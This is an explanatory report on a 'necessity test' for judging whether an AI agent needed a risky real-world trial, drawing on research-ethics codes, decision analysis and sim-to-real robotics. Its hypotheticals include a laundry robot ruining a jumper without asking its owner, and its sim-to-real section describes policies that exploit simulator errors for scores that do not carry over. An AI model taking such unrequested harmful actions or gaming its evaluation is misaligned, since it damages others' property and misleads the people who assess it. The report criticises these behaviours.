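# Judging whether an AI agent needed to explore in the real world

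## What the necessity test asks and where it comes from

The necessity test is a way of judging whether an artificial agent needed to try something in the real world to learn from it. An agent is any system that observes a situation, takes an action and adjusts its later behaviour to what happened, such as a warehouse robot, a pricing program or a language model with access to somebody's files. Some of what an agent tries will do harm, and some of that harm will be irreversible. Whoever applies the test asks whether the agent could have learned the same thing from another source, such as a simulator, records of past attempts, a model that predicts the results of actions, or a person who already knew. If one of these would have given a good enough answer, soon enough and with less total harm and expense, the trial was unnecessary. The same reasoning applies before a trial, when somebody has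 to decide whether to allow it, and after an accident.

### A jumper and a hot wash

Suppose a household robot does the laundry. Its policy (the rule that fixes which action it takes in each situation) is to wash cotton at 60 degrees and anything it does not recognise at 40. It finds a knitted jumper with no care label and a grease stain that a 40-degree wash has already failed to remove. The robot could wash the jumper at 60 degrees, partly to clean it and partly to find out whether this kind of garment survives. That would be exploration, which means taking an action at least partly to learn what it does. Because the jumper belongs to somebody, the wash would also be a real-world trial, which is exploration whose consequences fall on real people, property or systems.

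If the yarn is cotton, the stain probably comes out and the robot has learned something it can use again. But wool fibres may mat together in the wash, and then the jumper shrinks permanently. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls any irreparable error a catastrophe, and gives the example of a self-driving car that cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards. "Catastrophe" is too strong a word for a ruined jumper, but the robot likewise cannot undo the damage by doing later washes well.

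The robot also has other ways of finding out. The owner may know what the jumper is made of. The robot could put a loose thread from the inside seam in a cup of hot water, where it would felt just as the whole garment would. The manufacturer may hold records of thousands of similar washes. Each of these is an alternative source, meaning any way of getting the evidence without the real-world trial.

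### Heaven or Hell

In general, even a careful agent can't manage without any of this by simply exploring cautiously. Plaut and colleagues show why with a small problem they call "Heaven or Hell". An agent faces two actions it has never tried. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can't tell from what it has observed which is which, and it can't undo its choice.

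Suppose Heaven gives a reward of 1 per time step, Hell gives 0, and the agent runs for $T$ steps. Its regret is how much less reward it collects than a policy that knew the right action. If the agent picks the left-hand action with probability $p$, its expected regret is $(1-p)T$ when Heaven is on the left and $pT$ when Heaven is on the right. These add up to $T$, so whatever $p$ is, expected regret is at least $T/2$ in at least one of the two possible worlds. Learning theorists usually want the average regret per step to shrink towards zero as $T$ grows, but in that world it stays at one half or above.

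Adding a safe option does not help much. Suppose the agent can also stand still, for a reward of 1/2 per step. If it stands still forever, it never enters Hell, but it gives up Heaven and so loses $T/2$. If it waits a while and then chooses by coin toss, its expected loss is again $T/2$, because waiting has taught it nothing. In this sense, an agent with no outside evidence cannot be both safe and effective. It can either refuse every untried action and miss the benefits of the good ones, or try them and eventually take one it should have avoided.

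Suppose the agent receives a single report from elsewhere about which action is the good one, and the report is correct with probability $r$. An agent that follows it has an expected regret of $(1-r)T$. At $r = 0.99$ this is a hundredth of $T$, compared with half of $T$ without the report. At $r = 0.5$ the report doesn't help. The remaining chance of error is multiplied by $T$, so a source that is reliable enough for a choice with short-lived effects may be far too unreliable for one with lasting effects.

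Plaut and colleagues sort the earlier mathematical work by how it avoids the problem. Most of it assumes that every error is recoverable, for instance because somebody resets the agent from time to time or because every state remains reachable from every other. Some work makes the same assumption less obviously, by scoring the agent only against what it could still achieve from wherever it had ended up. By that measure, an agent that walks into Hell succeeds, because all actions there are equally good from then on. Anyone judging an accident can make the same mistake by praising how well the system coped once the damage was done. A smaller body of work gives the agent prior knowledge, such as a list of forbidden actions or a policy known to be safe. The smallest group lets the agent ask a mentor, meaning a person or other trusted source that can tell it what to do. Plaut and colleagues prove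 that, under certain assumptions, such an agent comes to do nearly as well as its mentor while asking less and less often.

The 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" already listed safe exploration as an open problem. The formal version adds a clear reason to look outside the agent for information. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) call the position of an agent that can learn only by trying actions directly "hopeless", then point out that hardly anyone in the real world is in that position. The impossibility result therefore doesn't excuse an agent that gambled when the evidence was within reach.

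### The four questions

The necessity test turns that observation into a procedure. For each alternative source that was available at the time, the judge asks:

1. Would it have answered the same question as the trial?
2. Would the answer have been reliable enough for the decision that hung on it?
3. Would the answer have come in time?
4. Would getting it have cost less in total than the trial, with expected harm counted on both sides?

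The trial was unnecessary if any available source, or any combination of them, passes all four. A developer defending a trial therefore has to show that every reasonable source fails, while a critic needs to find only one that passes.

The jumper example shows each way a source can fail. A simulator may accurately model how wet clothes move in the drum but contain no information about wool, so it can't be used to answer the robot's question. An owner who says "cotton, I think" has answered the right question. That answer may be reliable enough for a cheap jumper, but it probably isn't for one knitted by a late grandmother, and the robot should then look for stronger evidence. Whether a source is available in time depends on how long the decision can wait. If the owner comes home at six, the robot can ask about a jumper that can stay in the basket until then, but it can't wait to ask about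 a pan that is already on fire.

The question about cost needs some arithmetic. Say the jumper is worth £80 and there is a one in four chance that it is wool. The expected harm of the hot wash is then £20. Asking the owner takes a minute of their attention, which is worth much less than that. Sending a fibre sample to a laboratory might cost more than the jumper, so a robot does not fail the test by skipping it. The harms of the alternative also count. Checking the manufacturer's records may expose what other households own, and the harm of waking the owner at three in the morning would outweigh the possible damage to a sock.

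The judgement is *ex ante*, based on what somebody knew or could have known before the action. None of the four questions concerns how the trial came out. Suppose the robot runs the hot wash without asking, and the jumper turns out to be cotton. The trial was still unnecessary, because the robot could have asked the owner, who was in the next room.

### Necessity and proportionality

A trial can be the only way to find something out and still not be justified. The necessity test only compares the trial with other ways of getting the same evidence. Whether the trial was justified also depends on proportionality, which means weighing its risks against what the evidence is worth, and so comparing it with the option of not finding out at all.

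Whether a trial was necessary is a separate question from whether it was wrong. Suppose an agent runs a town's waterworks and could save money by learning how far it can cut the chlorine in the old pipes before people fall ill. If no laboratory figure applies to those pipes, no other town has kept records, and no engineer knows, then only a real trial could provide the answer. That trial would be necessary in the test's sense, but nobody should run it. A trial can also be unnecessary and harmless, as when a robot washes an old dishcloth at 60 degrees to see whether the dye runs, though it could have read the label.

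The question about total cost includes harm, but only to rank the trial against its substitutes. This ranking doesn't show that the trial was worth running, because a trial can be better than every substitute and still be worse than staying ignorant.

The older codes of research ethics draw the same line, in separate clauses. *The Nuremberg Code* (1947) consists of ten principles that American judges set out at the trial of Nazi doctors. Point 2 concerns necessity, but an experiment that satisfies it must also satisfy points 5 and 6. Point 5 rules out experiments where there is prior reason to expect death or disabling injury, except perhaps when the physicians also experiment on themselves. Under point 6, the risk should never exceed the humanitarian importance of the problem.

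### The ancestors of the test

Under point 2, an experiment should yield results for the good of society "unprocurable by other methods or means of study". In the passage leading up to the ten points, the judges attribute almost the same words to defenders of human experimentation, who justified the practice by claiming that its results could not be obtained any other way. Point 2 turns that defence into a condition, so researchers who had used it to justify their field in general would have to show that it was true of each experiment.

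Point 3 of *The Nuremberg Code*, which people quote less often, requires researchers to base an experiment on the results of animal experiments and on knowledge of the disease under study. So even when other sources of evidence can't replace a trial, researchers must still consult them first and use them to design it.

The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for medical research, usually comes next in histories of the necessity test, though it is more a source of rules for carefully conducting an already justified trial than of the test itself. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, the philosopher van de Poel (2015) matched each article of the Nuremberg Code, the 2013 version of the Declaration and part of the American federal rules on human subjects to the obligations it contains. He traces the demand to try other ways of gaining knowledge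 first to Nuremberg's point 2 alone. From the Declaration he takes duties to assess and minimise risk, to monitor it during the study, to stop or change the study if necessary, and to use sound methods.

European law has a rule much closer to the necessity test. An additional protocol to the Council of Europe's convention on human rights and biomedicine allows research on human beings only if there is no alternative of comparable effectiveness. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Additional Protocol to the Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* (2005) explains that effectiveness here refers to the expected results of the research, not the benefit to any one participant. Computer modelling and research on animals both count as alternatives. If comparable results are available by other means, researchers must use those means unless this is "clearly unreasonable". The report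 adds that the rule does not permit unethical alternatives. Proportionality is again covered in a separate article.

This standard is softer than "unprocurable" in one respect, because it can allow a trial when an alternative exists but would be absurdly burdensome. It is harder in another, because the alternative only has to be "comparable", so a researcher cannot dismiss it merely because the trial would have been a little more informative. The necessity test follows this version. An alternative is reliable enough if its answer would have been good enough for the decision, so a simulator that is worse than reality can still pass.

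Animal research has the most developed rule. Russell and Burch (1959), in *The Principles of Humane Experimental Technique*, introduced three aims, still called the 3Rs: replacement of conscious animals by insentient material, reduction of the number of animals, and refinement of procedures so that they hurt less. The replacement aim became law in the European Union's *Directive 2010/63/EU on the protection of animals used for scientific purposes* (2010). Article 4 requires member states to ensure that researchers use a scientifically satisfactory method without live animals wherever possible. Article 13 sets a narrower, firmer rule, prohibiting any procedure if Union legislation recognises another method of obtaining the result sought.

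These two articles differ on who decides whether an alternative is good enough. Under Article 13, a recognised method is good enough, and a researcher can look it up. Under Article 4, somebody has to judge whether the method is satisfactory for the purpose. For AI agents, this kind of judgement will probably be needed more often, because a simulator's adequacy depends heavily on what one wants to learn from it.

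The Directive also keeps the other considerations separate. Its preamble requires evaluators to weigh likely harm to the animals against the project's expected benefits. Subject to a safeguard clause, Article 15 forbids procedures that involve severe and probably long-lasting suffering that nobody can relieve, even where no alternative exists.

An animal experiment that was necessary when it was authorised can later become unnecessary. *Implementation of alternatives during the course of an authorised project*, a guidance document on the Directive, covers projects whose authorisation can run for up to five years. If a replacement becomes available during that time, researchers may no longer use the animal method, even though their permit would have covered it. By the same logic, a developer who showed last year that only live trials could teach an agent some skill can't rely on that finding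 this year if somebody has since built a good simulator.

Replacement also has limits, which its advocates have admitted from the beginning, so even a strict replacement rule can allow many experiments. Russell and Burch thought that progress would be gradual and that replacement was unlikely ever to cover all of experimental biology. More than sixty years later, the UK government's *Replacing animals in science* (2025) attributes the limited adoption of alternatives to how accurately they can replicate biological systems, though its ministers are more hopeful about the newest methods.

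### From the clinic to technology

All these rules developed around planned experiments. Van de Poel extends them to new technology in general. He calls a technology experimental if there is too little operational experience with it to assess its benefits and risks straightforwardly. His example at the time was Google Glass, whereas a bridge of a familiar design would not qualify. Introducing an experimental technology into society is then a kind of experiment, even if nobody calls it one.

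His framework has sixteen conditions, which he derives from four principles of medical ethics. The first seven come from the principle of doing no harm. Condition 1 is that there is no other reasonable way to gain knowledge about the risks and benefits. The next six apply once the experiment has started. Those running it must monitor it, be able and willing to stop or change it, contain the risks, scale up deliberately, keep the set-up flexible so that society does not get locked in, and leave society's capacity to absorb shocks intact. The duty to do good requires a reasonable expectation of social benefit and a clear distribution of responsibilities. Respect for autonomy requires that the people affected know about the experiment, can influence it and can withdraw, and that democratically legitimate bodies approve it. Justice requires protection for the vulnerable, a fair spread of hazards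 and benefits, and reversibility of harm or, failing that, compensation.

The necessity test corresponds to only one of the sixteen conditions in this scheme, so it should not be treated as the whole judgment. The test also differs in scope. Van de Poel counts field tests among the "other means" that should come before a technology enters society. For an agent, a field test may already be a real-world trial if it affects a stranger's car or a customer's database, and then it needs its own justification.

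Van de Poel leaves out the medical codes' requirement of a favourable balance of benefit to risk. He argues that weighing the two takes fairly accurate knowledge of both, and that a technology is experimental because that knowledge is lacking. This is a problem for proportionality and, to a lesser extent, for the necessity test, whose question about total burden also requires an estimate of expected harm. The problem is smaller for the necessity test because one can often tell, without knowing how bad the trial might be, that asking the owner would have been less burdensome.

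### Effects that appear only in use

Van de Poel also presents the most serious objection to relying on evidence gathered beforehand, drawing on David Collingridge and Charles Lindblom. Collingridge described a dilemma of control. A young technology is easy to change, but nobody knows its social effects, and by the time those effects are clear, the technology is too entrenched to change easily. Lindblom, a political scientist, argued that people have too little information, and too little capacity to process it, for comprehensive planning, and that they usually do best by taking small steps and correcting them. If this is right, anticipation will always miss things. It may even do harm by drawing attention to dramatic but improbable scenarios and away from more mundane, likely problems. Van de Poel proposes introducing technologies gradually, watching what happens and adapting.

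The objection that some effects appear only in use creates a dilemma for the necessity test. The judge must either pass every trial as necessary, because no simulator or archive could have revealed those effects, or pass none, by insisting that somebody should have foreseen them.

But the test requires an agent to exhaust only the reasonable means, not every conceivable one. Van de Poel's condition 1 includes the word "reasonable", and he evidently sees no conflict between that condition and the gradualism of the others. He would exhaust the reasonable means first, then proceed in small, monitored, stoppable steps with whatever uncertainty remains. A judge also applies the test to one question at a time. People may well be able to learn how household robots will change family life only by living with them, but that does not excuse a robot that fails to check whether a particular jumper will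 survive a 60-degree wash, which it can find out without trying it.

The objection also applies only to sources that rely on anticipation, and not every alternative source does. Plaut and colleagues concede that training an agent entirely in a controlled laboratory is not enough, because a sufficiently general agent will meet situations in the real world that nobody prepared it for. They propose an agent that notices an unfamiliar situation when it arises and asks a mentor for help then, so the mentor does not need to have foreseen it.

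The reply doesn't settle how much effort "reasonable" requires. A developer in a hurry will conclude early that no reasonable means are left. The Council of Europe tries to limit this by excusing researchers from an alternative only where using it would be *clearly* unreasonable, but whether a case meets that standard is still open to argument because it can't be measured.

### The standing of the test

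Van de Poel calls his conditions a first attempt. He offers them as a framework for argument rather than a checklist, and considers each one binding unless a weightier moral reason overrides it. The necessity test deserves at least as much caution, because its core comes from research ethics, its four questions draw on decision analysis and machine learning, and the combination is not a settled standard for AI.

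The older rules don't fit perfectly either. They are meant for researchers who submit a written plan to a committee before anything happens. A learning agent may run thousands of small trials in a day, and quite possibly nobody decided that any one of them was an experiment. Someone who invokes the test against a developer can cite its respectable origins, but will still have to argue that it applies.

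## Comparing the value of a real trial with that of cheaper evidence

Under the necessity test, whoever wants to run a real-world trial first has to say what they would do differently depending on the result. If they would do the same thing whatever happened, the trial has no value as information.

An agent that controls the temperature of a frozen-food warehouse could run a trial to find out whether fish keeps for a month at minus 10 degrees. If the owner's contracts require minus 18, the agent should keep the same temperature whatever the result, so the trial can't improve that decision and could ruin some fish. The knowledge may well be useful one day, as a developer might argue, but the judge should then ask which later decision the developer has in mind and apply the test to that decision.

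Being very unsure about something is also a poor reason to investigate it. In a 1966 paper reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984), Howard works through a company's bid for a contract. The company's own cost could be anything from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid anything from 0 to 2, with all values in each range equally likely. Its best bid is 5/4, for an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its own cost exactly would add 1/96 to that profit, whereas learning the rival bid would add 27/96. The range for the rival bid is only twice as wide, but learning it is worth 27 times as much because the company can then bid just below its rival, or stay out if the price is too low.

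### Perfect and imperfect information

Howard imagined a clairvoyant who offers to reveal an unknown fact to a company for a fee. The most the company should pay the clairvoyant is also the most it should pay for any experiment on the same fact, because no experiment can do better than reveal the truth.

In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), Raiffa and Schlaifer had already given the general formulas. Let $\theta$ be the unknown fact, $a$ an action, and $u(a,\theta)$ what the action is worth if $\theta$ is true. $E$ stands for an average weighted by probability. The expected value of perfect information is then

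$$\text{EVPI} = E_\theta\big[\max_a u(a,\theta)\big] - \max_a E_\theta\big[u(a,\theta)\big].$$

In the first term, the decision-maker learns the fact and then picks the best action for it, while in the second, they have to pick one action before learning the fact and accept its average result.

Most real sources are fallible. If a source gives a report $z$, the decision-maker can only update the probabilities and choose the action that now looks best. Raiffa and Schlaifer call the gain from doing this the expected value of sample information:

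$$\text{EVSI} = E_z\big[\max_a E_{\theta\mid z}[u(a,\theta)]\big] - \max_a E_\theta\big[u(a,\theta)\big].$$

A source's net gain is its expected value of sample information (EVSI) minus its expected cost. EVSI is never negative, because the decision-maker can ignore what the source reports, and it is never higher than the expected value of perfect information (EVPI). A judge can therefore dismiss any source that costs more than EVPI without knowing how accurate it is.

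The cost in these formulas can depend on the experiment's outcome, so it can include the harm done when a trial goes badly. But Raiffa and Schlaifer assume here that one can subtract the cost at the end. That assumption fails if the trial changes what the later choice is worth. For instance, if the warehouse's customers all leave after a bad trial, it no longer matters much which temperature suits their food.

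### A warmer warehouse

Suppose now that the contracts do allow the warehouse agent to let the temperature rise a little at night to save electricity. This example and its numbers are invented. The new setting has a 0.9 probability of being safe. Adopting it gains the owner 100 if it is safe and loses 1,000 in spoiled food if it is not. Keeping the old setting gives 0.

Without more evidence, adopting the new setting is worth $0.9 \times 100 - 0.1 \times 1000 = -10$ on average, so the owner should keep the old one. With perfect information, the owner would adopt the new setting only if it were safe, for an average of $0.9 \times 100 = 90$. EVPI is therefore 90.

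The agent could try the new setting in one room for a week. This would show whether the setting is safe, but if it isn't, the trial would ruin food worth 400. The trial is worth $90 - 0.1 \times 400 = 50$, which is better than doing nothing, so the agent would be right to run it if it were the only source of evidence.

The owner also has a simulator of the building, which costs 5 to run. It flags 90% of unsafe settings, but it also flags 20% of safe ones. The probability that the new setting is safe and passes is $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$, and the probability that it is unsafe and passes is $0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$. An owner who adopts the setting on a pass, and otherwise keeps the old one, nets

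$$0.72 \times 100 - 0.01 \times 1000 - 5 = 57.$$

So the simulator alone is worth more than the trial alone, although it gives the wrong answer 19% of the time. Most of its mistakes are false alarms, and a false alarm only means missing a saving of 100.

The owner can do better still by running the trial after the simulator, but only on a pass. The trial then catches the rare unsafe setting that the simulator missed, at a cost of 400 instead of 1,000:

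$$0.72 \times 100 - 0.01 \times 400 - 5 = 63.$$

A trial after a flag isn't worth running, because it would gain $0.18 \times 100 = 18$ from false alarms but lose $0.09 \times 400 = 36$ in spoiled food.

Finally, the owner could ask the engineer who installed the refrigeration. Asking costs 3. There is a 0.6 chance that she knows the answer and gives it correctly, and otherwise she says that she doesn't know, in which case the owner goes on to the simulator. This plan nets

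$$0.6 \times 90 + 0.4 \times 63 - 3 = 76.2.$$

### Why the order matters

By these calculations, an agent that started with the real trial ran it unnecessarily. Under the best plan, the owner still gets to a real trial about 29% of the time, when the engineer doesn't know and the simulator gives a pass. The test therefore covers the order of the sources as well as the choice between them, because each answer determines whether the next, more harmful source is still worth using. Even if a developer is right to argue after an accident that somebody would have had to try the setting eventually, that doesn't excuse trying it before the less harmful sources.

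The order of the cheap sources also matters. If the owner runs the simulator before asking the engineer, the whole plan's net value falls from 76.2 to 73.2, because the owner pays for a simulation even when the engineer could have settled the question.

A real trial can be the better choice even when a simulator is available. Suppose the simulator flags only half of the unsafe settings. Simulating first and trying the setting only if it passes then nets $72 - 0.05 \times 400 - 5 = 47$, which is less than the 50 from trying at once. Simulating first becomes the better of the two when the simulator catches more than about 57% of unsafe settings, so the judge needs at least a rough figure for how often it misses them. With the weaker simulator and nobody to ask, the direct trial would be the best plan. If the engineer is available, the owner should still ask her first and go straight to the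 trial if she doesn't know, for a net value of 71.

The engineer is valuable largely because she admits when she doesn't know. Suppose instead that she always answered confidently and was wrong 40% of the time. Whether she said "safe" or "unsafe", the best next step would be to simulate the idea and try it if the simulation passed, because her "unsafe" would not be reliable enough to justify dropping the idea. Her answer could not change the plan, so asking her would only reduce the net value from 63 to 60.

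### When somebody else bears the harm

So far the owner's calculations have included all the harm. Now suppose the food belongs to tenants who rent space in the warehouse, and their contracts make them bear a one-off loss. Permanent spoilage would still cost the owner 1,000, because the tenants would leave. But an owner who ignores other people's losses would put the cost of a bad trial at 0 instead of 400.

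| Plan | Net value, all harm included | Net value, tenants' loss left out | Chance that a trial ruins food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old setting | 0 | 0 | none |
| Try at once | 50 | 90 | 10% |
| Simulate, adopt on a pass | 57 | 57 | none |
| Simulate, try on a pass | 63 | 67 | 1% |
| Ask, then simulate, then try on a pass | 76.2 | 77.8 | 0.4% |

Leaving out the tenants' loss reverses the conclusion. Running the trial immediately nets 90, the full value of perfect information, which no other plan can beat. Even asking the engineer first and going straight to the trial if she doesn't know would net only 87. The owner has made no arithmetic mistake and might sincerely believe that the trial was the sensible first step.

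A judge who doubts a developer's calculation should first check whose losses it includes. Here, the calculation would have to leave out quite a large part of the tenants' loss to change the ranking. Asking first beats trying at once if the calculation includes more than 50 of the 400, and simulating first beats trying at once if it includes more than about 256. This report discusses later whether the owner is responsible for the tenants' loss.

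### Algorithms that choose for themselves

Engineers who tune a machine's settings face a simpler version of this choice when they decide between using a simulator and running slow tests on the real machine. They usually use Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of how performance depends on the settings and uses it to choose what to test next. When the tests differ in how closely they match reality, this is called multi-fidelity optimisation.

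Marco, Berkenkamp and colleagues (*Virtual vs. Real*, 2017) built an early method that decides at every step whether to simulate or run a real experiment. They used it to tune two settings of a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart. A simulation took about 1 second and a real attempt took 30.

Their model treats the real cost of a setting $x$, meaning how badly the controller performs, as the simulated cost plus an error:

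$$J(x) = J_{\text{sim}}(x) + J_{\text{err}}(x).$$

It keeps an estimate of both parts, with a margin of uncertainty. A simulation gives information only about the first part, while a real attempt measures the sum. From these estimates the algorithm calculates how likely each setting is to be the best. It then considers every possible next test, simulated or real, and picks the one with the highest value of

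$$\frac{E[\Delta H_i(x)]}{t_i}.$$

Here $\Delta H_i(x)$ is how much the test would reduce the entropy of those probabilities, a measure of how widely they are spread over the settings. The effort $t_i$ is 1 for a simulation and 30 for a real attempt. In the run that Marco and colleagues describe in detail, the algorithm did nine simulations, one real attempt, three more simulations and a second real attempt, then stopped.

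Over ten runs, the version with the simulator needed an average of 2.7 real attempts and 11.9 simulations, compared with 3.5 real attempts for the version without it. This saved little time, taking about 93 seconds instead of 105. The larger benefit was that the version with the simulator always found a setting that kept the pole up, while the version without it failed to do so in four of the ten runs. The averages do not appear to include a few initial experiments that Marco and colleagues used to set some of the model's assumptions.

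Using this formula for the necessity test would require changing what it counts. Marco and colleagues suggest that effort could include wear on the machine as well as time, but they do not mention harm to other people. One could add expected harm to the 30, but that number is the same for every real attempt, and some settings are much more dangerous than others. The formula also assigns value to certainty about which setting is best even if the leading candidates perform equally well, in which case the answer would be worth almost nothing by Raiffa and Schlaifer's definition. These problems matter little for a pole on a laboratory bench, where a backup controller takes over if an attempt goes wrong, but a warehouse full of fish has no such backup.

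A more recent successor drops the automatic choice between simulator and track. Zhao, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Learning of Vehicle Controller Parameters via Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization*, point out that carmakers simulate first and test real cars later, rather than alternating between the two. Their method keeps this order, starting from the simulation results and correcting them with each real lap. They applied it to the six settings of a steering controller, with 80 simulated runs and then 17 real laps in a Volkswagen Golf.

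The first of the 17 real laps was the best, and the method had chosen its settings from simulated data alone. Its cost-function value was 0.258, compared with 0.351 for settings that engineers had tuned by hand. The settings that did best in simulation scored 0.282 on the track, so the simulator was useful even though it didn't identify the best settings. In five of the later laps, the settings were so poor that the car couldn't complete the course.

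The last sixteen laps turned out to contribute nothing to the choice of settings. That doesn't show that they were unnecessary, because nobody knew after the first lap that it would remain the best, and Zhao and colleagues say they still can't confirm that no better setting exists. The question before each further lap was whether the improvement one could expect from it was worth the risk of losing control of the car. Their method doesn't make that comparison, but they call the failed laps highly detrimental and plan to add safety constraints. A review of the field, *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), cites several constrained and "safe" variants, for tasks including room temperature control.

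### Wrong starting probabilities

All the warehouse calculations depend on the initial 0.9 probability that the new setting is safe. If the owner is 99% sure instead, adopting the setting without any evidence is worth $99 - 10 = 89$, and perfect information adds only 10. The simulator becomes worthless, because this owner would go on to the trial even after a flag. Going straight to the trial nets 95, slightly more than the 94.4 from running the simulator first.

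If the true probability is 0.9, this owner's preferred plan nets 50, while the best plan would have netted 76.2. Overconfidence makes the owner underestimate the harm of the trial, and also makes the cheap evidence that would have corrected the mistake look like a waste of money.

So the judge can't simply accept the developer's figure, but often doesn't need an exact one. If the other numbers stay the same, asking first is better than trying at once whenever the chance that the setting is unsafe is above 1.25%. The judge only has to decide whether someone with the information available at the time could reasonably have believed the risk was lower than that. If the evidence doesn't show which side of such a threshold the risk was on, the judge can't use value of information to decide the case.

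### Sources that share an error

Two sources that agree are less reassuring if they would both have made the same mistake. Suppose the warehouse owner runs a second simulator with the same error rates as the first, and both pass the setting. If their errors are independent, the chance that the setting is unsafe falls to about 1 in 580. But if the supplier built both from the same incorrect data sheet, so that they always make the same errors, the chance stays at 1 in 73, as it was after the first pass. Agreement from an engineer who learned what she knows from that data sheet wouldn't lower it either.

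The error term in Marco and colleagues' model addresses part of this problem. Running the simulator again reduces the uncertainty about $J_{\text{sim}}$ but not about $J_{\text{err}}$, the simulator's error. In their cart experiment, the error term started with 24 times the variance of the simulator term, so unlimited simulation could remove at most 4% of the total initial variance at any one setting. The simulations were still useful, mostly because they ruled out settings that would have let the pole fall.

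A developer who claims to have run ten thousand simulations before a trial may have learned little more than one who ran a hundred, if the simulations all drew on the same information. Anyone judging the case should ask where each source got its information and count sources with the same origin as one.

### Looking only one step ahead

Sources of evidence can be worth more together than the sum of their separate values. In Howard's bidding example, knowing the company's cost is worth 1/96 and knowing the rival bid is worth 27/96, but knowing both is worth 29/96. Valuing each source separately and picking the highest can therefore miss a better combination. The cart algorithm works roughly this way, since it scores only the next test.

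In extreme cases, each source is useless on its own. Suppose the warehouse has one of two equally common types of door seal, and the new temperature is safe with only one of them. The simulator can show which type is safe, but that doesn't help an owner who doesn't know which type the warehouse has. Inspecting the doors doesn't help either without the simulation. A judge who considered each source separately would reject both and conclude that the trial was necessary, even though the two together would have shown whether the new temperature was safe.

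Counting future uses of the result can also strengthen the case for a real trial. If the owner has ten identical warehouses and can use the result in all of them, trying at once in one room nets 860, while simulating first and trying only on a pass nets 711. A false alarm in the simulation now forfeits the savings from ten warehouses instead of one, but the trial puts no more food at risk than before. Asking first still nets the most, at 881. A developer with large plans therefore has a better argument for a trial than one with a single warehouse, though the tenants whose fish is at risk gain nothing more from it.

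### Harms that are hard to price

These calculations require an estimate of the loss from spoiled food, but a rough one is often enough. The judge doesn't need to know whether the tenants would lose 300 or 3,000, because asking first is better than trying at once for any loss above 50.

The calculation fails if a harm is so great that no price seems high enough. Counting a death as an infinite loss makes every plan with any chance of causing one infinitely bad, so a 10% chance is treated the same as a 0.4% chance. In a 1980 paper in the same collection, Howard tries to avoid this by pricing small risks instead of lives. He imagines offering a person $1,000 to take a pill that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing them painlessly. A person can give a sensible answer to this offer even if no sum would persuade them to accept certain death.

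But Howard says that only the person at risk, or an agent they have appointed, may ethically use this method, and that nobody may impose a large risk on somebody else without consent. He proposes that society set a limit on the risk of death that one person can impose on another, and that courts forbid any higher risk unless whoever imposes it has insurance to cover the damages. He expected those damages to be much larger than the economic values of life in use at the time.

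If Howard is right, the owner can't set the price of the tenants' risk, and a developer can't set it for strangers. The judge would first rule out any plan that exposes people to more risk than they have accepted or society allows, then compare the remaining plans by value of information. Suppose a bad trial would kill somebody instead of spoiling fish, and the limit on the risk of death is 0.1%. Every plan in the table that involves a trial is then ruled out, including the one with a 0.4% chance of harm. If adopting an unsafe setting would also be fatal, using the simulator alone is ruled out too, because it leaves a 1% chance of adopting one. The owner can still ask the engineer, and keep the old setting if the engineer doesn't know. That plan nets 51, slightly more than trying the new setting at once was worth when only fish were at risk.

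## What a simulator or test copy can settle

The warehouse calculations assumed that the simulator flags 90% of unsafe settings. Somebody has to establish that figure, and it holds only for one question. The same program might predict the air temperature in the middle of a room to within half a degree but not model the pallets by the door, where fish thaws first. It would then estimate electricity use well but spoilage poorly. The judge therefore needs to know whether the simulator's errors could change the answer to the question at hand. Knowing whether it is realistic in general doesn't help much.

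The sim-to-real gap is the difference between what happens in a simulator and what happens in reality. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) divides it into the reality gap, which is the difference between the simulated and real environments, and the performance gap, which is the difference in how well a particular policy performs in each. A simulator can be inaccurate in many ways and still predict a policy's performance well, if the policy doesn't depend on the inaccurate parts. But a policy trained in a simulator may learn to exploit its errors and earn a high score that won't carry over to the real environment. A pass is therefore weaker evidence if the agent was trained in the same simulator used to test it.

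To check whether a simulator can settle a particular question, one can start by listing the ways the harm could happen. The fish could spoil because warm air comes in through the door, the compressor fails to restart, or the thermometer hangs in a cold corner and reads too low. If the simulator leaves out one of these causes, a pass is no evidence about that cause. The causes it includes can be checked with a simple diagnostic that *Physical AI* (2026) describes for robots, which is to replay identical commands in simulation and on the hardware and compare the responses. The warehouse owner can often do this without putting any fish at risk, by running last winter's settings through the simulator and comparing the result with the temperatures recorded then.

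### Where the gap comes from

Some of the gap between simulation and reality comes from physics that simulators leave out. Aljalbout and colleagues note that most robot simulators treat bodies as perfectly rigid, and that they rarely model batteries. A real battery's voltage drops under load, so a real motor may deliver less force than the simulated one when the robot needs the most force. Simulators also typically ignore how wear and heat change a machine over the years.

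In other cases the simulator has the right physics but the wrong values for friction, weight or delay. Replaying commands often exposes these errors, because the real robot overshoots or responds sluggishly. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) adds that accurate modelling can often fix errors in a robot's geometry and calibration, while errors in friction, contact and deformation are harder to remove. Many simulators also simplify contact to run faster, so a convincing video of a simulated run is weak evidence of what a real robot would do.

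A simulator's sensing can also be unrealistic. The simulator may give the agent the exact position of every object, whereas a real camera gives a noisy, delayed and partly blocked view. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, count this as a gap in observation, separate from any error in the physics.

People are especially hard to simulate. Simulated pedestrians usually follow set paths and react in a few basic ways, and Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy could exploit this unrealistic behavior. For agents that deal with customers, developers often have a language model play the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) points out that these simulated customers may behave differently from real ones, and that automatic scores may differ from real people's judgments of whether the agent completed the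 task. Automatic scoring can also be wrong for robots. *Physical AI* gives the example of a simulated part that counts as correctly inserted because it reached the right depth, although it would not hold in a real fixture.

### Actions that nobody takes

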